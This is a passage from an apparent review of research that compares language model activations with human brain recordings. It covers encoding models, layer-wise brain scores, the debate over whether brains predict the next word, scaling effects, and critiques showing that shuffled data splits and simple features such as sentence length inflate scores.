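| week, tall | −0.15 | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| month, tall | −0.22 | 1.22 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The pairs come in the same order in both dissimilarity columns, so the rank correlation between the columns is 1. The brain's values lie closer together, and the model and the brain region have different numbers of units and voxels, but neither difference matters. But three pairs would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so a real experiment needs many more words. Sixty words, for example, give 1,770 pairs.

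Encoding models and representational similarity analysis can disagree. If only 50 of the 1,000 entries in a model's vectors correspond to anything in the brain, an encoding model can give the other 950 weights near zero and still predict well. Basic representational similarity analysis counts all 1,000 equally, so the match could look poor. This makes it the stricter test of whether two systems arrange words alike overall. An encoding model is better at showing which features matter in which voxel, and it can predict the response to a new word.

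### Nouns and the verbs around them

In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008) represented nouns without using a neural network. They relied on an idea from computational linguistics, that the words found near a word reveal something about its meaning. Using a trillion-word collection of text, they counted how often each of 60 concrete nouns, such as "celery" and "airplane", occurred with each of 25 verbs, including "eat", "push" and "run". Scaling these counts gave each noun a static embedding of 25 numbers, one for each verb. For "celery", the number for "eat" was 0.84.

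They predicted the activity of voxel *v* for a noun *w* as a weighted sum:

*yᵥ* = Σᵢ *cᵥᵢ fᵢ*(*w*)

Here *fᵢ*(*w*) is the noun's number for verb *i*, and *cᵥᵢ* is a weight learned from the scans. Nine people viewed each noun six times with a picture of the object. Mitchell and colleagues fitted the weights on 58 nouns, predicted brain images for the other two, and tried to match the predictions to the real images. They succeeded 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The rates for individual participants ranged from 68% to 85%.

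Harder versions of the test indicate that the vectors were better at distinguishing between categories than between words in the same category. When the researchers removed every noun in the test words' categories from the training data, so that a model tested on "celery" and "airplane" had been trained on no vegetables or vehicles, accuracy fell only to 70%. When both test words came from one category, such as "celery" and "corn", accuracy fell to 62%.

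The choice of verbs mattered. Mitchell and colleagues replaced the verbs with 115 different sets of 25 random words, which averaged 60% accuracy and reached 68% at best. They concluded that the brain represents objects partly through the senses and movements used in dealing with them. For instance, the weights for "eat" predicted activity in a region associated with taste. But the participants were also looking at pictures, and some of the best-predicted voxels were in visual cortex. Vegetables look more like one another than like vehicles, so the predictions may have succeeded partly because of how the objects looked rather than what their names meant.

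### A precedent from vision

The practice of comparing a network's layers with areas of the brain came from research on vision. Yamins and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex while monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, in varied positions and on unrelated backgrounds. They then generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, and used each network's outputs to predict the recordings.

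Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the activity of neurons better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 across networks with randomly chosen designs, and 0.78 across networks that the researchers had optimised for recognition without using any brain data.

Yamins and colleagues then built a four-layer network that recognised objects about as well as people did in their tests. Each layer predicted the inferior temporal cortex better than the layer below, and the top layer gave the figure of 48.5%, nearly double that of the best earlier model. The middle layers were good predictors of V4, an earlier visual area that supplies the inferior temporal cortex with most of its input. A hypothetical predictor given the correct category every time did considerably worse than the network, so category knowledge alone could not explain the result.

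The result supports the idea that a difficult problem has few good solutions. It also led researchers to expect that network layers would correspond to brain areas in order. According to *STSBench*, later studies found that early layers predict V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers predict V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. But even in vision, this ordering may not be necessary for accurate prediction. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human brain activity, and the networks learned representations without that hierarchy (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*).

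Such comparisons are harder for language. An image network starts with pixels and ends with the name of an object, and neuroscientists know roughly which brain areas correspond to each end. Jain and Huth point out that nobody knows what the highest level of representation is for language.

### A map of word meaning

Huth and colleagues used ordinary speech instead of single nouns. Seven people, including two of the researchers, listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories from the American radio programme *The Moth Radio Hour*. The researchers gave each word a vector of 985 numbers, based on how often it occurred within 15 words of each of 985 common words in a large collection of books, Wikipedia pages and online comments.

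A brain area might respond to the sound or pace of speech rather than its meaning. To separate these, Huth and colleagues added the rates of words and phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the individual phonemes as extra features in the regression, then discarded their weights. The features for meaning still predicted activity during a new story across large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes.

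The weights also show which kinds of words each voxel responds to. Huth and colleagues found about four main dimensions in these weights that the participants shared. The most important one ran from words about people and social life to words about touch, places, numbers and visual appearance. The researchers combined the seven brains into an atlas with 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right, each responding most to certain kinds of meaning.

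This atlas covers much more of the brain than the mostly left-sided language network, and is nearly symmetrical between the hemispheres. So the correspondence between brains and vectors learned from text extends beyond the areas that specialise in language, at least for the general topic of what someone is hearing. The maps looked alike from person to person, which could reflect inborn wiring. But all seven participants had grown up in Western industrial societies, and Huth and colleagues acknowledge that shared experience could explain the similarity equally well.

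### The effect of context

Static embeddings leave out context, so Jain and Huth replaced them with activations from a language model. They trained a three-layer long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type common before transformers, on more than 20 million words of online comments. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a running state, which it uses to predict the next word. A smaller precedent was a 2014 study, cited by Toneva and Wehbe, that compared an earlier kind of recurrent network with magnetic recordings of brain activity in people reading.

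Jain and Huth used the same story recordings for six listeners. They varied the number of preceding words that the LSTM received from 0 to 19 and tested each layer separately, making 60 encoding models in total. Each layer had 985 units, the same as the number of entries in Huth and colleagues' static embedding, so any advantage of the contextual models could not come from having more features.

Nearly all the contextual models predicted brain activity better than the static embedding did. In every layer, performance improved with more context and levelled off after 10 to 15 words. Some of the advantage over the static embedding came from a better learned vector for the current word itself, since the first layer beat the static embedding even when the LSTM received only that word.

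To isolate the effect of context, Jain and Huth corrupted it. In one test, they replaced the preceding words with random ones. Predictions from all three LSTM layers became worse, and those from the second and third layers were mostly worse than predictions from the static embedding. In another test, they gave each word the context from a different place in the stories where the same word occurred. These contexts were plausible but not what the listener had just heard, and prediction again became worse. This is good evidence that the brain areas in question, like the LSTM, carry information about the preceding words as well as the current one.

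Short contexts best predicted activity in the auditory cortex, while longer ones worked better in areas that process meaning. Differences between layers were small by comparison. The second layer predicted best overall, whereas the pattern found in vision would have favored the third. With only three layers and a narrow margin, this was at most a hint that the pattern differs for language.

### Middle layers predict best

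Toneva and Wehbe tested deeper models, using recordings of eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a scanner, one word at a time, for 45 minutes. They compared the recordings with four models, two of which were transformers. BERT has 12 layers and learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, while Transformer-XL has 19 layers and carries information over from earlier stretches of text. The other two models were ELMo, built from two LSTM layers, and a sentence encoder that averages word vectors.

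They first checked whether the models' vectors for ten words of text held information about more than the latest word. Earlier experiments had found that some brain areas respond consistently even to disconnected words, while others do so only for sentences or longer passages. Vectors for single words mainly predicted activity in the first group of areas. The ten-word vectors from BERT, Transformer-XL and ELMo predicted activity in parts of both groups. The sentence encoder did much worse in the areas that need connected text, perhaps because averaging is a crude way to combine words.

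Next they varied the layer and the length of the context. When the context was longer than 15 words, the middle layers predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers' predictions improved steeply over the first few words of context but got worse after about ten. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew. ELMo has just two LSTM layers, so it provides little evidence about middle layers, and the finding depends mainly on the two transformers.

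Toneva and Wehbe scored predictions with a two-way test rather than a correlation. For each small patch of cortex, they checked whether 40 seconds of recorded activity lay closer to the prediction for the right 40 seconds of text than to the prediction for another stretch. Chance was 50%, as in the test by Mitchell and colleagues. About 80 words go by in 40 seconds, so a model could succeed by following the general course of the story without accurately predicting the response to each word. The participants read the chapter only once, so there were no repeated recordings from which to estimate a noise ceiling. The study can therefore show that middle layers beat the others, but not how close they came to the best possible prediction.

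Toneva and Wehbe also examined what information a good prediction might rely on. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the skull with millisecond timing, on three people reading the same chapter. About 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, ELMo's static vector for the word began to predict activity over the visual cortex. The number of letters in the word could predict much of the same activity. At around 200 milliseconds, the overlap was instead with what the word's part of speech could predict. A vector learned from text can therefore predict brain activity partly because it encodes something as superficial as word length.

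Toneva and Wehbe also switched off BERT's learned attention, one layer at a time, so that each token drew equally on all the others. In the deeper layers this made predictions of brain activity worse, as one would expect, but in the first six layers it made them better for contexts of up to 25 words. The attention BERT had learned in those early layers seems to have made its vectors less similar to the recorded brain activity.

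Toneva and Wehbe then gave the altered versions of BERT 13 tests of grammar, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a complicated subject. The altered versions did significantly better than the original on eight. They suggest that making a model more brain-like could also improve its grasp of language. Their evidence is mixed, because the eight gains came from changes to three different layers. The change to the second layer, for example, raised accuracy from 85% to 93% on one type of sentence but lowered it from 79% to 72% on another.

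By 2019, researchers believed that context improves the prediction of brain activity and that a model's last layer is not its best predictor. The first belief had better support because Jain and Huth had shown that the wrong context makes predictions worse. The second came from small groups of participants and a few models, and it had no agreed explanation. It has held up well enough that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) calls it the "intermediate-layer advantage". Both findings concern the information that brains and models represent, and on that point they count against the prediction that the two would differ because of their different origins. The order in which brains and models process a sentence was a separate question, and the mismatch with vision had made it harder to answer.

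## Transformer language models as predictors of brain activity, from 2020

### A test of 43 models

Toneva and Wehbe had compared four models, too few to show which properties make a model a good predictor of brain activity. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models. A few were static embeddings, such as GloVe vectors, and a few were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time as an LSTM does. Most were transformers, including versions of BERT and GPT-2.

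The researchers used three existing sets of recordings. They analyzed only the voxels, electrodes or regions that the localizer had identified as part of each person's language network.

| Recordings | People | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, over two experiments | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
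| ECoG, reading | 5 | 52 unconnected sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI, listening | 5 | Stories of about five minutes each | 0.20 | 32% |

For each layer of each model, they fitted a linear regression to 80% of the material, predicted the responses to the other 20%, and correlated the predictions with the recordings. They did this five times, holding back a different fifth each time. A model's brain score was the correlation for its best layer divided by the noise ceiling.

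They set their ceiling by predicting one person's recordings from other people's, rather than by playing the same passage twice. They then estimated how good that prediction would become with an unlimited number of people. This ceiling measures how much of the response people share, so a model could in principle exceed it by capturing something particular to one person.

GPT-2 XL had the best scores overall, whereas earlier models had typically captured 30% to 50% of the predictable signal. But the ceilings are low, and a perfect score at a ceiling of 0.32 means a correlation of 0.32 with the actual recordings, or about 10% of their variance. For the ECoG data, a perfect score would account for about 3%. The equivalent ceiling for single neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex is 0.82. GPT-2 XL therefore captured nearly all that could be learned from two of the datasets about a typical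 person's response, which is much less than the language network's full activity. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reanalyses the recordings and argues against relying too heavily on such scores.

Models ranked fairly consistently across datasets. Their scores on the two fMRI reading experiments correlated at 0.94, and scores on those experiments correlated at 0.63 with scores on the stories and at 0.50 with scores on the ECoG data. In GPT-2 XL, middle-to-late layers did best on both fMRI datasets, while earlier layers did best on the ECoG data. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that the ECoG responses were to single words and the fMRI responses to whole sentences.

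To find what the best models had in common, they kept each model's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its activations to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. Models whose activations allowed better predictions also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the datasets. The correlation was significant for both fMRI datasets but not for ECoG. Performance on a collection of other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not predict brain scores.

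The models' activations also predicted the time spent on each word by about 180 people reading stories at their own pace. Models that predicted reading times better tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.65.

Schrimpf and colleagues also scored every model before training, when its weights were still random. Untrained GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. Random word vectors of the same length reached less than 15%, so a large number of features alone can't produce such a score. The researchers suggest that an untrained transformer already blends the vectors of neighbouring words over several distances, and that this blend may resemble the gist a reader keeps. Training raised scores by 53% on average.

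They compare training a model to a child's learning, and developing new architectures to evolution or selective breeding, since engineers keep the designs that work. If the comparison holds, a brain might also start with much of the structure it needs for language. But engineers chose the transformer because it worked well on language, whereas evolution shaped most of the brain's circuits before language existed.

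### Brain scores in the course of training

The 43 models differed in size, design and training text at once, so it is hard to tell what raised their scores. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, avoided this problem by training 36 small transformers on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. Half learned to predict the next word, and half learned to fill in missing words, as BERT does. The transformers had 4, 8 or 12 layers and vectors of 128 to 512 numbers. Caucheteux and King saved each one at about 100 points in its training, which gave them some 3,600 networks of very different ability.

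The brain data came from 102 Dutch speakers, who each spent an hour in an fMRI scanner and another hour under magnetoencephalography. They read unconnected sentences of 9 to 15 words, one word at a time.

The correlations were tiny because each response came from a single presentation and the averages included brain areas that hardly respond to language. The ninth layer of a 12-layer transformer reached 0.048 for fMRI and 0.041 for magnetoencephalography. When Caucheteux and King predicted each person's responses from everyone else's, they got 0.060 and 0.020. The transformer therefore predicted the magnetoencephalography recordings twice as well as other people's responses did, which confirms that a ceiling based on other people's responses is not a strict upper limit.

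Networks that predicted words better had higher brain scores. For middle layers, the correlation across networks was 0.81 for fMRI and 0.86 for magnetoencephalography. Prediction ability accounted for more of the differences in brain score than the amount of training, the position of the layer or any feature of the network's design. Untrained networks again scored above chance, at 0.019 for fMRI.

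But the networks that predicted words most accurately were not the best at predicting brain activity. Among the networks that learned to predict the next word, fMRI scores peaked at 0.056 in those that guessed 32% of words correctly, and were significantly lower in the most accurate networks, which guessed 46%. Caucheteux and King suspect that the most accurate networks had become too specialised in a task that is only part of what a brain does with a sentence, which is why their title describes the convergence as partial.

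### Brain activity before a word begins

A correlation between word prediction and brain scores cannot show that people predict words as they listen. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). Nine epilepsy patients, with 1,339 electrodes in total, listened to a 30-minute podcast story without being asked to predict anything.

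The researchers measured how predictable the story was by having 50 other people guess each of the 5,113 words in its transcript from the ten words before it. Their guesses were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". How often people guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it. In one passage, a man sets up a camera and throws down some cookies as bait. GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 as the next word, and "monkeys" was also the most common human guess.

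Goldstein and colleagues then used each word's vector to predict the patients' brain activity at different moments before and after the word began. With static GloVe vectors, this worked at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. Predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the start of the word, but better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, activity before the word fitted the vector of the guess, and activity afterwards fitted the vector of the word the patient actually heard. Words with high surprisal produced stronger activity about 400 milliseconds after they began.

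Contextual embeddings from GPT-2 predicted activity at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 where GloVe embeddings had not predicted it. Many of those 71 lay in areas that combine information over longer stretches of speech. Predictions became much worse when the researchers swapped the embeddings of different occurrences of the same word, such as "monkey" in sentences 5 and 50. Jain and Huth had already obtained the same result with a different kind of model, an LSTM, and a different recording method, fMRI.

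Goldstein and colleagues conclude that brains and models like GPT-2 share three principles. Both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in context. The researchers do not claim that brains and models do this by the same internal mechanisms.

### Prediction as a shared objective

Such results led many researchers to believe that brains and language models resemble each other because both have the objective of predicting what comes next. Schrimpf and colleagues propose that the human language system is optimised to predict words in order to extract meaning. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. They found that a model's activations fit the recordings better when combined with information about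 words further ahead, and inferred that brains predict over several timescales. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) argues that brains and AI probably arrived at next-word prediction independently.

This interpretation would strengthen one reply to the argument from different origins, namely that a hard problem has few good solutions. If a listener and a transformer both predict the next word, they face much the same problem, and their different histories should matter less.

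Antonello and Huth (2024) offer another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. To predict words well, a model has to pick up parts of speech, topics, which noun a pronoun refers to, and much else. These features are useful for almost any language task. A brain that used them for some other purpose would still match the model, so the match would be weak evidence that the brain predicts words.

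Antonello and Huth tested whether brain scores are better explained by skill at predicting the next word or by how general a model's vectors are. They used 97 sets of vectors from word embeddings, language models, translation programs and programs that label words by grammatical category or similar properties. The brain data came from five people who had listened to about five hours of podcasts in a scanner. Across the 97 sets, brain scores correlated at 0.85 with each set's ability to predict the next word, which replicates the earlier finding. To measure generality, they compressed the information relevant to each set into 20 numbers per word and checked how well those numbers could predict the other sets. This measure correlated with brain scores at 0.86, so the data could not distinguish the two explanations.

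Their next comparison shows that such correlations can mislead. They measured how well each set of vectors predicted the activations of a program that translates English into German, and this correlated with brain scores at 0.78. If such a correlation were enough to show that brains and language models share an objective, this one would show that the listeners' brains were translating the podcasts into German, which none of them spoke fluently.

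Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2. Its final layer predicts the next word best, so if the brain held similar predictions, that layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers cannot. In the 12-layer version, the ninth layer predicted brain activity best, and adding the twelfth explained no additional activity anywhere in the cortex.

The comparison of layers is weaker evidence than the comparison with translation, because the last layer has to be in a form suited to choosing among 50,257 tokens, and a brain that predicted the general sense of the next phrase would not need that form. Antonello and Huth find it plausible that brains make such abstract predictions, but they object that nobody has said what observation could refute the idea. They also acknowledge that fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect the predictions. In their view, encoding models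 provide evidence neither for nor against the theory that brains predict words.

Goldstein and colleagues had also found that a word's vector could predict brain activity from before the word began. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that this could happen without any prediction in the brain, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. For instance, "Holmes" is a good clue that the previous word was "Sherlock". A regression can therefore use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which occurs before "Holmes" begins.

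To test this explanation, they first reproduced the main findings in two sets of magnetoencephalography recordings. They then replaced the brain activity with things that cannot predict anything, such as the sound of the narrator's voice. The vector of a word predicted the sound that came before it, and in natural speech it did so better when the word was easy to guess. Researchers had treated both effects as signs of prediction when they appeared in brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out such dependencies by removing pairs of words that occurred more than once, but the effects in the sound remained after this correction and after a stricter one, which removed from each word's vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict.

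The same explanation might cover GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guessed word's vector could contain information about them even when the guess is wrong. Antonello (2026) accepts the criticism in a commentary on the new results, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, and calls for experiments that intervene in the brain instead of looking only for correlations. Antonello had already argued against the shared-prediction view, but the tests with sound are convincing on their own. People can predict words, as the 50 volunteers did when asked, but the recordings do not establish that listeners do it all the time or that it is the reason brains and models are alike. The similarity of their representations doesn't depend on either claim, because Antonello and Huth's explanation assumes it too.

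### Ordinary conversation and a model of speech

Studies that use podcasts or isolated sentences leave out language production, because the participants never speak. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025) used ECoG to record patients' brain activity during about 100 hours of real conversations, as they both listened and spoke. The recordings were compared with two sets of embeddings from Whisper, a program that turns speech into text. The "speech embeddings" came from Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound, and the "language embeddings" came from its decoder, which produces the words.

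*Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* (Schain and Goldstein, 2025) describes which embeddings predicted activity in which brain areas. When patients listened, speech embeddings best predicted activity along the top of the temporal lobe, where the brain processes the sounds of speech. A few hundred milliseconds later, language embeddings predicted activity in Broca's area. When patients spoke, the order reversed. Language embeddings predicted activity in Broca's area about 500 milliseconds before a word, and speech embeddings then predicted activity in the motor cortex, which controls the mouth and throat. After the word, speech embeddings predicted activity in the auditory areas as patients heard their own voices.

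The separation was incomplete, since language embeddings also predicted some activity in the auditory areas and speech embeddings predicted some in Broca's area. Both kinds of embedding predicted brain activity better than symbolic models, which describe language using explicit categories such as parts of speech.

Whisper always goes from sound to words, but its embeddings also predicted brain activity when people were speaking, which goes from words to sound. Since the steps come in opposite orders, the match in speaking must lie in what the two systems represent. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compares the timing of brain activity more closely with the layers of language models. Schain and Goldstein emphasise that a transformer takes in hundreds or thousands of words at once, while the brain's language areas seem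 to work through them one at a time.

### Larger models

By 2023 researchers could download models a hundred times as large as GPT-2 XL. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used the OPT family of models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, to predict the brain activity of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. The correlation between predicted and measured activity improved by about 15% between the smallest model and the one with 30 billion weights. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, but it stopped rising beyond 30 billion weights.

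The plateau may come from the regression rather than the models. Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 brain images per person, and their regression used each activation at four different delays. The 30-billion-parameter model has vectors of 7,168 numbers, which gives 28,672 features, and the 66-billion-parameter model has vectors of 9,216 numbers, which gives 36,864. When there are more features than images, as with the larger model, a better model can get a worse score.

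Adding more brain data improved predictions far more than using bigger models did. For the smallest OPT model, using ten times as many training stories raised prediction performance by 122%. A low brain score may therefore be due to a short experiment as much as to a poor model.

Larger models also predicted ECoG recordings better, up to about 7 billion weights. Ten epilepsy patients listened to a half-hour podcast, and researchers predicted their brain activity with four families of models that ranged from 82 million to 70 billion weights. The trend persisted when the researchers compressed every model's vectors to the same length, so the longer vectors of larger models don't fully explain it. It also held within the GPT-Neo family, whose models have 125 million to 20 billion weights and learned from the same text. The gain varied across the brain, and about a third of the electrodes showed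 clear improvement over the smallest GPT-Neo model.

Model size also affected which layers fitted brain activity best. The best fit came about three quarters of the way through the smallest GPT-Neo model, but in the first quarter of the largest for most electrodes. Antonello and colleagues found a similar difference in fMRI between OPT models, which peaked about three quarters of the way through, and models from Meta's LLaMA family, which peaked much earlier. The "intermediate-layer advantage" is a less precise rule than the results from small models suggested. Perhaps large models form the representations that match the brain early on and use their remaining layers for something else, but these experiments cannot show what.

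Lei, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models with fMRI recordings of people following a story. In *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?*, they report that better models also use their layers in a more brain-like order.

### Newer versions of Gemma and Llama

Newer models are usually more capable but not always more similar to the brain. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, compared six models with recordings from thin electrodes inside the brains of 26 native Chinese speakers. For a technique called frequency tagging, the participants heard a steady stream of four syllables a second. Every two syllables made a phrase and every four a sentence, so phrases came twice a second and sentences once. Activity that repeats once a second indicates that the brain is grouping the syllables into sentences.

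The researchers gave the models the same kind of material and treated each syllable as lasting a quarter of a second, to look for the same rhythms in the activations. They examined individual units in the feed-forward step instead of the vector that a layer passes on. As a control, they scrambled the word order, which destroys the phrases and sentences but keeps the vocabulary.

They then used representational similarity analysis to compare units with electrodes. For each model, the table gives the average of the 100 strongest correlations in the left hemisphere.

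| Model | Sentences | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| Llama 2 | 0.645 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.644 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4 | 0.630 | 0.626 |
| Gemma | 0.582 | 0.575 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.514 | 0.522 |

GPT-2, the oldest of the six models, was closest to the brain. Google's Gemma 2 was closer than the original Gemma, but Meta's Llama 3.1 was further away than Llama 2. All six matched the left hemisphere better than the right, where the averages for sentences were between 0.405 and 0.450. These averages include only the best-matching pairs, which makes them much higher than ordinary correlations between models and recordings, so it would be a mistake to compare them with brain scores from other studies.

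An and colleagues attribute Llama 3.1's low figure to its training text, which contained more code, reasoning problems and foreign languages than Llama 2's, as well as text written by other models. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on different mixtures. The number of specialised units cannot explain the result either. Units that tracked phrases or sentences made up at most 11% of any layer in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1, but their peak share also fell from 27% in Gemma to 22% in Gemma 2, even though Gemma 2 resembled the brain more closely than Gemma did.

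These results are compatible with the gains from size. The comparisons within OPT and GPT-Neo varied the size of models with similar designs and training, whereas successive versions of Llama and Gemma differ in many ways at once. The scores also measure different things. Frequency tagging isolates the grouping of words, while listening to a story involves all of language processing.

An and colleagues found one difference between brains and all six models. From the auditory cortex towards the frontal language areas of the brain, electrodes that tracked phrases became less common and electrodes that tracked sentences became more common. In the models, units for phrases and units for sentences were concentrated in the same layers, and the correlations between their distributions ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. So a model can represent the same groupings as a brain without separating them into different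 stages.

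## What else can produce a high brain score

### Transformers with no training

In the test of 43 models by Schrimpf and colleagues, GPT-2 XL reached about half of the noise ceiling before any training. Its weights were random, so it contained no information about words or grammar. If a brain score measures how much a model resembles the language network, an untrained model should score close to zero.

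One explanation is that the design of a transformer makes its processing brain-like from the start. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AlKhamissi and others took this idea furthest, proposing to think of the brain's language processing as an untrained encoder that feeds a trained decoder. If they are right, the similarity cannot come entirely from text that human brains have shaped, because some of the similarity exists before the model is trained on any text. The other explanation is that high brain scores reflect something much simpler than language processing.

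Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that a model's design alone is not enough to produce a high score. An untrained GPT-2 predicted brain activity well above chance when its random starting weights followed the standard settings of a public software library. When they instead drew every weight from a bell curve centred on zero, it scored about zero, although signals still passed through all its layers. They suggest that the standard starting weights may be comparable to the innate structure of a brain. Other researchers re-examined how the scores had come about and found a more mundane explanation.

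### Neighbouring sentences on both sides of a split

Schrimpf and colleagues tested their encoding models on a randomly chosen fifth of the material at a time. In the experiment with short passages, this shuffled split usually put some sentences of a passage in the fitting set and others in the test set. A contiguous split would have held back whole passages for testing.

The choice matters because fMRI signals change slowly. The sentences of a passage appeared eight seconds apart, and blood flow takes almost that long to respond fully. A reader's alertness can also carry over from one sentence to the next. Neighbouring sentences therefore tend to have similar recordings, regardless of their content.

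Suppose one voxel responds to four passages as follows, and the test set contains the third sentence of each passage.

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (test) | Sentence 4 | Average of 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Skiing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Clarinets | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Gloves | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One rule is to guess that each test response equals the average of the other three in its passage, which gives 8, 3, 6 and 1. These guesses correlate at 0.99 with the real responses of 9, 2, 6 and 1, even though the rule ignores the words and uses only which sentences belong together. If the whole passage about gloves is in the test set instead, it has no other responses to average. The best available guess for all four of its sentences is then 5.7, the average of the other three passages, and a constant guess cannot track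 how the responses vary from sentence to sentence.

GPT-2 XL processes each sentence along with the earlier ones in its passage, so sentences from the same passage get similar activation vectors. With 1,600 numbers per sentence and only about 300 sentences to fit, a regression has more than enough weights to distinguish individual passages.

Feghhi, Hadidi and others tested how much this matters on all three of Schrimpf and colleagues' datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*. They built a baseline that contains no words. It gives each sentence its own entry and blurs that entry only into neighbouring sentences of the same passage. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted the responses to the passages better than GPT-2 XL did. Hadidi and colleagues extended the analysis to 45 models and three ways of extracting activations. The baseline matched or beat GPT-2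 XL on all three datasets.

With contiguous splits, the baseline scores zero by construction. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but in the analysis by Feghhi and colleagues, the model still explained between 3% and 4% of the variance in responses to the passages. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported a score close to a ceiling equivalent to about 10% of the variance. The percentages were calculated somewhat differently, but the gap is large enough to cast serious doubt on the near-perfect score.

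Some of what the baseline predicted was probably the brain's response to the text rather than noise, since sentences from one passage share a topic and this could make neighbouring recordings similar. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that these datasets cannot separate the effect of a shared topic from noise.

### Rankings that depended on the split

Shuffling changed which layers and models scored highest, rather than raising every score equally. On the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, and its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, Hadidi and colleagues found correlations of −0.60 to −0.86 between the two sets of scores, depending on how they extracted the activations. Schrimpf and colleagues had published a graph in which middle-to-late layers did best, but the scores they released separately show the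 shuffled pattern. Feghhi and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. Contiguous splits therefore support the intermediate-layer advantage on the passages, but on the stories they favored early layers.

Hadidi and colleagues retested the link between word prediction and brain scores, using 36 of the original models and the original measurements of how well they predict words. With contiguous splits, the correlation was significant only when they included static embeddings, which do poorly on both measures. Among models that take context into account, better word prediction did not go with a significantly higher brain score on any of the three datasets.

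GPT-2's lead over models like BERT also disappeared, though only partly because of the split. Researchers often use the vector at a sentence's full stop to summarise the sentence. This suits GPT-2, which works from left to right and can gather the whole sentence into its last vector. BERT uses the words on both sides of every position, so its full stop has no special role. Even with contiguous splits, about half of the comparisons on the passages significantly favoured left-to-right transformers when Hadidi and colleagues used the full-stop vector, but fewer than a tenth did when they averaged or added up the vectors of all the tokens.

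### Sentence length and position

Contiguous splits stop the leak, but a model's score can still come from simple properties of the text. Feghhi and colleagues considered the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, from first to fourth, both of which anyone could record without understanding English.

To find out how much of a language model's success such features can account for, they fitted one regression with the simple features, one with the language model's activations, and one with both. If *R*² is the share of variance that a regression explains in new data, the overlap is

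overlap = 1 − (*R*²(both) − *R*²(simple)) / *R*²(model)

Suppose the simple features explain 3.0% of the variance, the language model explains 3.2%, and the two together explain 3.6%. The model adds 0.6 points to what the simple features explain. That is 19% of the 3.2 points it explains alone, so the other 81% overlaps with the simple features.

For the untrained GPT-2 XL, Feghhi and colleagues found an overlap of 98% in one of the two passage experiments and 100% in the other. They also explained how an untrained network can carry information about sentence length and position. The feed-forward step suppresses negative numbers, so its outputs are positive on average even when its inputs are centred on zero. Adding up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence therefore gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The information about position comes from a vector that GPT-2 adds to each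 token to mark its place. These vectors are random before training, but each place always has the same one, so the vectors for all third sentences, for example, resemble each other.

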